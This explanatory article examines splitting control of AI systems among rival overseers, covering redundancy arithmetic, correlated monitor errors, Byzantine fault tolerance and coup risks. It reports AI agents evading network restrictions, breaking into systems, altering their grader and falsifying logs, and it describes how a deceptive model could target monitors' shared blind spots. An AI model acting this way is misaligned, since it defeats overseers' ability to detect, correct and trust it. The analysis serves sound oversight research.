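# Should control of a powerful AI system be split among rival overseers?

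## What does it mean to split control of an AI system?

Control of a powerful AI system is split when no person, company, state or other AI system can decide alone what it does. Advocates have proposed several ways to split it. AI systems might argue against each other before a judge, or one company's software might monitor another company's model. Several parties might each hold part of the key that unlocks a model, or several governments might jointly run the computers it needs. These schemes divide control among overseers, meaning people, organisations or AI systems with the power to inspect, judge, approve, block or stop what an AI system does. The AI system they check is the overseen model.

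The idea of splitting control is much older than computers. Constitutions divide power among a legislature, an executive and courts, and many firms require two signatures on a large cheque. Controlling an AI system differs from controlling a treasury because the system may deceive its overseers and anyone with the right files can copy it.

### Six powers

"Control" can mean different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a repeated loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. Control in this sense is also relative, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical definition, in which control means that identifiable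 people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that still changes the outcome.

It helps to divide control of an AI system more finely, into six powers: to see what the system does, judge it, start it, direct it, change it and stop it. Suppose a company has trained a model that can write and run software unaided, and is about to release it to customers, including a hospital. A different party could hold each power.

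The power to see might go to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and will publish its findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted a critic, Sydney Von Arx, who said that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. One of them, Apollo Research, must bring OpenAI in before any substantive talk with an employee who approaches it without pre-approval. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo secured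 the right to describe these limits in public, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Once the hospital is using the model, people cannot review everything it does. They can leave some of this work to a monitor, an AI system or program that checks another AI system's behaviour and can raise an alarm or block an action.

A different laboratory could do the judging, by testing an early version of the system and reporting how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes tests of this kind before each major launch since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outsiders examined, among other things, whether the model could deceive people, subvert oversight or help with hacking. But at most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

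The decision to start, which here means releasing the model, might belong to the chief executive or to a safety office with authority over releases and no stake in shipping the product. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) recommends the latter. After the release, the hospital's staff direct the model. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) gives the final say over a single action, such as changing a patient's record, to the organisation that deploys the model and is accountable for the result, because a developer with that power would have "authority without consequence". Wang, who writes from a company and mostly about business uses, still gives developers a strong say over which dangerous capabilities reach customers.

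Whoever holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the power to change it, because engineers can use them to retrain it to behave differently. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can also run the model, which complicates the power to stop it. The company can shut down its service, and so can the owner of the compute, the specialised chips and data centres that large AI systems need for training and running. The hospital can only cut its own connection. But if a thief has a copy of the weights and some compute of his own, none of these actions would stop his copy.

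Some division of control, then, already exists in real companies, but it is lopsided, because the developer has let outsiders see and judge and has kept the rest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive that sets out principles for legislation, says that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A developer that is "required" to do so is one that somebody else can restrain, rather than one that restrains itself.

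### Three dangers

One reason to divide these powers is that the AI system itself may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount an episode from the findings of a UN-mandated scientific panel. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and passed messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They also altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, so an overseer who relied on those logs would have learned very little.

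In the same episode, OpenAI's engineers made an honest mistake. They had full access and noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A second reviewer might have helped, provided that they did not misread the traffic in the same way.

The third danger comes from people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on others. Soldiers, civil servants and workers can all refuse an order, and in mature democracies coups are rare largely because soldiers do refuse. AI that can replace those people removes the brake, and Forethought, a research organisation, sees three ways in which this could happen:

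- Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- Someone inside an AI company could build in a secret loyalty. A chief executive might order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, that generation would do the same to its successors, and the military would eventually buy the result.
- A handful of people could keep the best systems for hacking, strategy or weapons design to themselves.

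The argument applies only to AI that surpasses the top human experts in these fields, and the first two routes also require governments and armies to have adopted such systems widely. Given those conditions, most of Forethought's recommendations involve splitting control. It recommends that different teams control different stages of development, that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that contracts let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. Where several AI developers are about equally strong, their systems could monitor each other.

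One objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup is strong enough to abolish the safeguards first. Forethought concedes part of this, but replies that removing some of the safeguards takes more than one person, and that many potential usurpers would attempt a coup only if they happened to get an easy chance. The second point is a plausible guess about character.

### Duplicated, separated and rival overseers

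People use the phrase "checks and balances" for three arrangements that protect against different things.

Duplicated overseers do the same job and have the same interest. For example, two engineers at the company read the same test results, or two copies of one monitor watch the same model. Duplication is a sensible defence against slips of attention. It protects much less against correlated errors, which are mistakes that two overseers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and not at all against a boss who can pressure both engineers. Buying from several suppliers does not necessarily help. Forethought points out that if every supplier of military AI uses one AI developer's systems to build its products, that developer could still subvert them all. For a similar reason, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a design for keeping AI agents within legal limits, allows for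 a rule that the monitor run on a different model from the agent it watches.

Separated powers give overseers different jobs, so that none can complete an action alone. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes this arrangement inside one computer system. One component proposes actions, a second decides whether policy allows them, and a third issues permission to act only if the second approves. If the first component proposes rerouting network traffic to raise sales during a software release, and policy forbids that, the second refuses and the first must find another way. The same principle applies to staff. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that the team that trains AI agents to perform well should not also set the thresholds for catching their misconduct.

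*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which concerns science done by machines, lists separation of powers and independent judgment as two principles, though they are easy to confuse. When powers are separated, no component repeats another's work, so if the policy in the example above is bad, the component that issues permissions will still carry it out.

Rival overseers have conflicting interests, so each gains from exposing another's error or abuse. The classic argument for them is in James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to adopt the United States Constitution. Madison thought that written boundaries between the branches of government would not hold by themselves. Each branch had to be independent, with as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and no dependence on them for pay. Above all, the people in each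 branch needed both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist encroachment. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," with "opposite and rival interests" making up for the lack of better motives.

Present arrangements do not fully meet Madison's tests. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company, which partly meets the test on pay, but the company chooses them. An embedded evaluator that exposes a fault may gain reputation but may also not be invited back, so it is perhaps only partly a rival. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and pay evaluators from a common fund run by an independent body.

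The analogy with government is weak in two ways. First, Madison's officials already had ambitions, whereas an AI monitor has no career to advance. Either training must give it something that works like a motive, or the motive must belong to the company behind it. Second, Madison expected a large republic to contain so many interests that an unjust majority could seldom form, but advanced AI has few players. As of April 2025, by Forethought's count, only three companies had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. With so few rivals, collusion is easy. Overseers could cooperate with each other, or with the system they oversee, against the people they are meant to serve, while still appearing to be rivals. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) says that preventing a seizure of power depends on ensuring that no single coalition can disable every route by which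 the rightful authorities could recover control. Three off-switches in separate buildings would not meet this condition if access to all of them depended on one login service.

### Two errors and the rules for deciding

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. An unsafe approval lets through a harmful action or a wrong answer, as when a reviewer passes a model that leaks the hospital's records. A false block stops a harmless action or rejects a correct answer, which also harms people, such as the patients a good model would have helped.

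With several overseers somebody must also decide how their votes combine. The general form is a k-of-n rule, under which any k of n overseers must agree before something happens. It then takes n − k + 1 refusals to prevent it. For five overseers who are voting on a release, the familiar rules look like this:

| Rule | Approvals that release the model | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may approve | 1 | 5 |
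| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| Unanimity (any one may block) | 5 | 1 |

For any given set of votes, raising k, the number of approvals required, can turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse. So a stricter rule can only reduce unsafe approvals and add false blocks. This assumes that reviewers vote the same way under either rule, which is doubtful because a reviewer who knows that four others are checking may check less carefully.

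The effect of requiring unanimity also depends on what the overseers are voting on. If they must all agree to start a model, any one of them can block it, but if they must all agree to stop a model that is already running, any one of them can keep it going. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that rocket launches take the cautious approach of requiring unanimity to start. The launch team polls every station, and one "no-go" holds the rocket.

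Madison still distrusted the absolute veto. He thought its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Swiss banking has a modern example of the first problem. The regulator FINMA had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

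### The case for one controller

If an AI system starts doing damage at machine speed, a single controller who can shut it down will act faster than a committee that needs three signatures. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which generally favours dividing power over AI, grants that distributed systems cope badly with shocks that hit everything at once. The developer also usually knows the model best, so it may see a danger before any outsider does.

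A single controller is also easier to secure, because every additional party with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Forethought accepts that merging AI development into one project could improve security, reduce racing between companies and free money for safety work. It still advises against a merger unless other risks require one, because a single project would leave nobody outside with the skill to check it. For dangerous capabilities, it recommends giving access to auditors and several branches of government, but not to the public.

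Splitting control can also make it harder to tell who is to blame for a decision, which is clear when one person decides. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named individual, "not a committee", behind every consequential decision, but they also want an outsider to hold a power to stop. These demands are compatible if each power has one holder, but hard to reconcile when several parties hold the same power jointly, as they do under any k-of-n rule with k above one.

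### Four kinds of proposal

In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge can reach a correct answer it could not have worked out alone.

In cross-company monitoring, one developer's monitor watches another developer's model. The monitor may have different blind spots from one trained by the model's own developer, and a competitor has less reason than that developer to keep quiet about what it finds.

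With divided keys, each party holds a key share, which is one part of a cryptographic key that unlocks the AI's weights or authorizes a dangerous action. The key works only when enough shares are combined. If three of five shares are required, two holders who conspire cannot unlock anything.

Under joint control of compute, several states would share authority over large stocks of chips or the data centres that house them. Large models cannot run without compute, so a state with a veto over its use could help stop a model even if it had never held the model's weights.

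## How much safety does another overseer add?

All four kinds of proposal add overseers, and the usual argument for adding them comes from engineering. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who imagined a car with two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. With a third circuit, all three fail one time in a thousand.

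Suppose that either of two overseers can block an action, and that each independently misses 10% of the harmful actions an AI system attempts. A harmful action gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Adding a second overseer that is no better than the first therefore blocks 90% of the harmful actions the first would miss.

John von Neumann set out the principle of redundancy in 1956, in work on how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains why regulators came to depend on it. American aviation rules require that the safety-critical parts of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, a rate no laboratory can test directly. But if tests show that a part fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, engineers can square that number to get a probability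 of 0.00000001 that both parts in a pair fail. This calculation is valid only if the two parts fail independently.

### Shared mistakes

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and the ash clogged and stopped all four engines. They restarted only once the aircraft had sunk below the cloud. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Downer also describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996. Its guidance computer shut down after producing a number too big for the system to handle. The backup, an identical computer, did the same a few milliseconds later.

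Two overseers can share a weakness in this way, and a correlation, r, measures how far they do. It is 0 when their misses are independent and 1 when they always miss the same actions. If each overseer misses a share p of harmful actions, independence would have both missing p². At the other extreme they would both miss p, so the largest possible excess over independence is p − p², or p(1−p). The correlation is the fraction of that excess which actually occurs, and so:

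joint miss rate = p² + r·p(1−p)

With p at 10% and r at 0.25, this comes to 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or 3.25%. We get the same figure if we suppose that the overseers succeed or fail together in a quarter of cases and judge independently in the rest, which gives 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 1%. The second overseer is still well worth having, but the pair lets through more than three times the 1% that simple multiplication gives.

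Multiplying the overseers' miss rates becomes more misleading as the overseers get better. If each misses 1%, a correlation of 0.25 between their misses makes the joint miss rate about 26 times what it would be if they were independent. For the aircraft parts that fail with probability 0.0001, a correlation of 0.01 makes a double failure a hundred times as likely as the engineers calculated.

These rates are also averages over cases that nobody chose in order to evade the monitors. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that security is harder than safety because the threat comes from intelligent people who may think of an attack the designers did not. A deceptive model that worked out which 3.25% of harmful actions both monitors miss could confine itself to those.

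The benefit of a third overseer is harder to estimate, because r describes only pairs. It depends largely on whether the overseers share a blind spot or find the same cases difficult. If a quarter of cases fool either everyone or no one, three overseers all miss 2.6% of harmful actions, and adding more can't bring that below 2.5%. If cases instead range gradually from easy to hard, the figure is 1.5% for three overseers and about 0.1% for nine, under a standard statistical model with the same r.

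### What nine opinions are worth

Sometimes overseers give graded scores, such as an estimate of how dangerous a model is, and somebody averages them. Here the effect of correlation has a neat form. Let each score have an error with variance σ², the average squared size of its random error, and let every pair of errors have correlation r. When K scores are added up, each contributes σ² to the variance of the total, and each of the K(K−1) ordered pairs contributes a further rσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

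σ² × (1 + (K−1)r) / K

Independent scores would have given σ² divided by their number. The correlated group is therefore as good as an independent group of this size:

effective number = K / (1 + (K−1)r)

As K grows, this approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Overseers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
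| 9 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 4 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.25, nine overseers are worth three independent ones, and a thousand would be worth slightly less than four. Someone who could afford nine similar overseers would do better to buy four independent ones. The 0.25 is only an illustration, and the correlation between real AI models has to be measured.

Even this somewhat overstates the benefit, because the formula covers only errors that scatter around the truth. If every overseer underestimates a danger by the same amount, their average estimate will be too low by that amount.

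### The cost in false blocks

Extra overseers also stop more harmless actions. Suppose two independent overseers each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions, and either can block an action alone. Both pass a harmless action 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so together they stop 9.75%. Five such overseers would stop 23% of harmless actions and nine would stop 37%, even if none of them ever used a veto to obstruct on purpose.

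Harmful actions are usually rare, which makes the trade-off look worse. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. On average, a single overseer lets one of them through and wrongly blocks about 500 good actions. A second, independent overseer has a 90% chance of catching the remaining harmful action, but it blocks about 475 more good ones. That is more than 500 false blocks for each extra harmful action stopped. This is well worth it if the harmful action would have leaked every patient's records and a false block takes up ten seconds of a nurse's time, but it may not be if a false block delays treatment.

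Correlation between the overseers' errors does not change the ratio of extra catches to extra false blocks, provided that the correlation, r, is the same for both kinds of error. It reduces both by the same factor, 1 − r. A correlated overseer therefore adds fewer catches and fewer false blocks than an independent one, but costs just as much to run.

False blocks can also lead to unsafe approvals. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) observes that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat safeguards that hinder their work. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember. If a hospital's monitors refuse nearly one good request in ten, its staff will probably find a way around them.

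### Majority votes

A majority vote avoids much of this drawback. If three independent overseers have the same error rates as before and two must agree to block an action, the group misses 2.8% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.7% of good ones. A single overseer would miss 10% and wrongly block 5%.

The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. In its simplest form, an odd number of voters choose independently and sincerely between two answers, one of which is right, and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 73% with nine and about 98% with 101.

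Independence is again the weak assumption. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked 16 small language models to judge another model's answers against reference answers. The researchers then formed every possible panel of three from the five most accurate judges and took each panel's majority verdict. Three independent judges who are each right 89% of the time would reach nearly 97% by voting, but these panels improved on 89% by only 0.06%. The judges must have made largely the same mistakes, perhaps because all five came from two families of models. Some of the overlap may also come from errors in the answer key, since one wrong label makes every judge look wrong at once.

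The other assumption, that each voter does better than a coin toss, must hold for the kind of case being judged, which a good overall record does not guarantee. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse under majority vote. For example, five independent monitors might be excellent on ordinary cases but each have only a 30% chance of spotting a rare, well-disguised attack. A majority would catch it just 16% of the time, because the vote overrules a correct warning from only one or two monitors. A rule that lets any one monitor block would catch it 83% of the time.

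### Corrupt overseers

Bribed or hacked overseers do not err at random. Computer scientists who design networks of machines that must keep agreeing plan for the worst case. They work out how large a network must be if up to f of its machines may do anything, including coordinate to send false messages, and the rest must still agree.

When all overseers check the same fact, such as whether a file is identical to the approved one, a group needs 2f+1 members to tolerate f corrupt ones, because the f+1 honest members can outvote them. With only 2f members, the vote could be a tie. So three overseers can tolerate one corrupt member, and five can tolerate two.

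The group must be larger if a corrupt member can tell the others different things. Suppose overseers A, B and C must decide whether to release a model. A's tests were clean and B's found a fault. C, who is corrupt, tells A that C's tests were clean and tells B that they found a fault. A and B cannot wait for every vote, because a corrupt member could then block a decision by keeping silent, so each must be ready to act on two votes out of three. If messages between A and B are slow, A counts two votes for release, B counts two against, and they act on opposite decisions.

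A fourth overseer solves the problem. Each member waits for three matching votes out of four. Any two sets of three share at least two members, and at most one of those is corrupt, so at least one honest member belongs to both sets and has voted the same way in each. In general, a group of n with up to f corrupt members can wait for only n − f votes, and two sets of that size share at least n − 2f members. For at least one of these to be honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease made the problem famous in 1982 with a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

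A developer could play the same trick by sending a well-behaved model to one evaluator and a different model to another. Digital signatures partly solve this. If everyone has to sign what they send, and messages reliably arrive on time, the evaluators can compare signed copies and expose the contradiction, so 2f+1 members are enough again.

Both thresholds depend on someone being able to set an upper limit on f, the number of traitors. Seven overseers can withstand two traitors under the stricter rule, but if all seven run on one developer's model, a secret loyalty in that model would corrupt all of them. The mechanism that counts the votes can also fail, and adding a backup would require another mechanism to choose between the two. A 1993 report to the Federal Aviation Administration, which Downer cites, conceded that some such mechanisms "just have to work correctly".

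### Landau's airliner and Sagan's guards

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether this engineering logic applies to organisations. Martin Landau began his 1969 defence of duplication in *Public Administration Review* by describing an emergency landing he had been through. The rudder had malfunctioned, but the pilot later told him that other features of the aircraft had compensated. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is "a very redundant system".

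Administrative reformers of the time wanted the opposite for government. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) gives the example of the Pentagon under Robert McNamara. His budgeting system was designed to expose duplication, such as the Navy and the Air Force each building a fighter, and replace it with a single best solution. Landau thought it was a mistake to aim for zero overlap, which leaves an agency like an aircraft with only one way to steer.

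Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known case against relying on redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that more guards might produce less security. He pointed out that backup people, unlike backup parts in a machine, know about one another and change their behaviour as a result. He described three ways redundancy can backfire.

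Parts can fail from a shared cause, and an added part may itself supply that cause. Sagan gives the example of a jumbo jet on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in ten, which is far more often than any real engine does. A plane with one engine then crashes on 10% of flights, a plane with two on 8.2%, and a plane with three on 11.5%. Boeing did a similar calculation before giving its 777 two engines.

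An added guard can himself be a threat. When Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, received death threats in 1984, her protectors added guards. According to the *Transcript Insider Threats Panel* (2017), one of the new guards conspired with an existing one to shoot her. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

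*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) retells a nuclear example from Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*. The United States kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar fell silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost both sources of information at once and might have taken the silence for a Soviet strike.

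The joint-miss formula captures only part of this. Yellman (2006), who thought Sagan's article overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, separates failures with a common outside cause, like the ash cloud, from failures in which one part brings down another, like the engine fire. The formula handles the ash cloud well. But for any r between 0 and 1 its result is never above p, so it can't account for the possibility that a second overseer could make matters worse by leaking its copy of a model's weights.

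Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to pick up the slack. He modelled it with a lone guard who is 75% effective, and took 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. If the guards are otherwise independent, two of them stop an attack 84% of the time, three 83%, five 56% and six never. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* presents these figures as research findings about witnesses to crimes, but Bunn treats them as assumptions and says that no public data exist on how strong the effect is. Bunn also shows that the results depend heavily on these assumptions. If each added guard cuts every guard's effectiveness by 15% instead of 15 percentage points, the chance of stopping an attack rises to about 92% with five guards, then declines slowly.

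Adding guards can even make each one better. Some American nuclear guards told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects that a larger force would be more likely to fight. It would also have enough people to require that nobody perform a critical task alone. Against three attackers, a single traitor would be disastrous in a force of five guards but a much smaller problem in a force of twenty.

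Shirking does happen around nuclear weapons, however. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Sagan writes in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that no one double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The plane sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the required guards. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004 after more than 100 reviewers missed switches that were apparently upside down. Norman suspects the same cause, though an error in drawings they all relied on would also have led them to miss the problem.

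Shirking raises p, which the derivation held fixed. If two overseers with a correlation of 0.25 each relax from missing 10% to missing 20%, they will jointly miss 8%, only slightly better than the 10% missed by one attentive overseer. If each misses more than about 23%, the pair is worse than one. There is no reason to expect an AI monitor to miss more because of other monitors if its operators don't mention them to it, but the staff who read its alarms might relax.

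Sagan's last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take extra risks because they feel protected. His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had a second ring in case the first leaked. On the night before the launch, managers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, at first supported a delay. According to the extracts in Farnam Street, all four senior managers changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. Nobody considered that the cold would affect both rings. Other scholars blame pressure to launch, or rules that had made danger routine, but the managers' own testimony supports Sagan's reading.

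The formulas give the share of harmful actions that get through but don't account for how many the system attempts. In the running example, a second monitor cuts the miss rate from 10% to 3.25%. If this reassures the hospital and it gives the model a little over three times as much dangerous work, as many harmful actions will get through as before.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a guard force that keeps hiring whenever security seems too low, to test how the three mechanisms interact. Infiltrators alone were enough to make security rise and then fall. Shirking alone wasted guards but did not reduce security. Extra risk-taking alone did not backfire either, though it kept the system close to its limits. The shirking result depends on the assumption that guards never lose more than 45% of their effectiveness, which Sagan's own model contradicts. The most useful finding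 is that security held up when managers' capacity to supervise guards grew along with the number of guards.

No one can work out the size of these effects from first principles, and Bunn proposes measuring them. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with laser-tag-style equipment, and the results could show how performance changes with the size of the guard force. The guards know when they are being tested, so the results would probably understate shirking. AI monitors are easier to test in this respect, since a developer can plant harmful actions in ordinary traffic and count how many get past one monitor, then two, then three. This measures the joint miss rate directly, without assuming that the monitors' misses are independent.

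## Do monitors from different companies make different mistakes?

The easiest way to add a second monitor is to run another copy of the first, but the copy would miss nearly everything the original missed. Forethought suggests having rival developers' systems monitor each other, which would avoid this problem. At the hospital, one developer's model would propose changes to patients' records, and a competitor's model would read each change and could block it.

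Developers now rely mainly on AI monitors to oversee the AI agents they run inside their own companies, and they often build those monitors from their own models, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, which discusses Apollo Research's plans for outside testing. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, describes how this works in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. A monitor reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning, but they may never look at the transcripts if the monitor flags nothing.

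A competitor's monitor would be checking another company's work, and its maker might even profit from finding a fault. It might also have different blind spots, since different people trained it on different data. Researchers have tested this last possibility most thoroughly, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers in the 1970s likewise hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, a vote among the versions would override any one team's bug. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Working from one specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, after which Knight and Leveson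 ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from Virginia failed on the same cases as programs from California. Often the students had made mistakes on the same hard piece of geometry. Some programs failed on the same difficult case even though their bugs were otherwise unrelated.

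The experiment is famous for refuting the assumption that programs fail independently, but its counts also show that the extra versions were worth having. A program picked at random failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a majority vote among three such programs would have failed on about 37. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, far less than the factor of several hundred that independence would have implied.

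### The same wrong answers

AI companies probably have more in common than those students did, because they train similar kinds of network on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

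The 60% measures how alike two models' answers are when both are wrong on the same question. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not the correlation r from the joint-miss formula. The similarity matters for a monitor that checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two, because it will miss the mistake if it has made the same one.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how features of a pair of models affect how much the two agree on errors. The last row of this table combines their separate estimates for the effect of each model's accuracy. A model one standard deviation above average is more accurate than roughly five models in six.

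| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | not measured | +7.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

On Helm, which includes many proprietary models, choosing a monitor from a different company adds very little diversity, and choosing two highly accurate models removes far more. Ancestry matters more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where many entries are retrained versions of a few free models. Company names are not a reliable guide to ancestry. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

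Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They used a different measure, which corrects for the fact that two good models will agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Where possible, the measure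 uses the probability a model gives each option, so that a model 51% sure of an answer does not count as identical to one that is 99% sure.

Part of the trend with capability may come from mistakes in the answer key of MMLU, the widely used set of exam questions that Kim and colleagues used. Where the key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked as making the same error, and these false errors make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a bad one's. Another explanation, similar to Knight and Leveson's, is that strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with a plausible wrong answer that other strong models also choose. In that case the models really do share errors, and a competitor's monitor would not catch them.

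### How much a different family helps

A monitor usually has to approve or object, which is simpler than choosing among four options. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used a task closer to this, asking 15 models that anyone can download to judge whether claims were true. The models came from five families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and the largest had more than 200 times as many weights as the smallest. They counted how often two models both accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement. For a pair of monitors, this would mean both approving the same unsafe action.

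They read each model's verdict in two ways, from its yes-or-no answer and from its internal representations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a claim. A simple classifier, called a probe, learned from labelled examples to tell from these numbers whether a claim was true. Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, and in that case probes could reveal errors that the answers alone would not.

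Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers, so the models were at least as alike internally as in what they wrote. This held even on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes, where the correlation was 0.36 for probes and 0.28 for answers.

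Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed false agreement, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which worsened the results for mixed pairs. When the researchers left them out, mixing families improved results by about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. That gain was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

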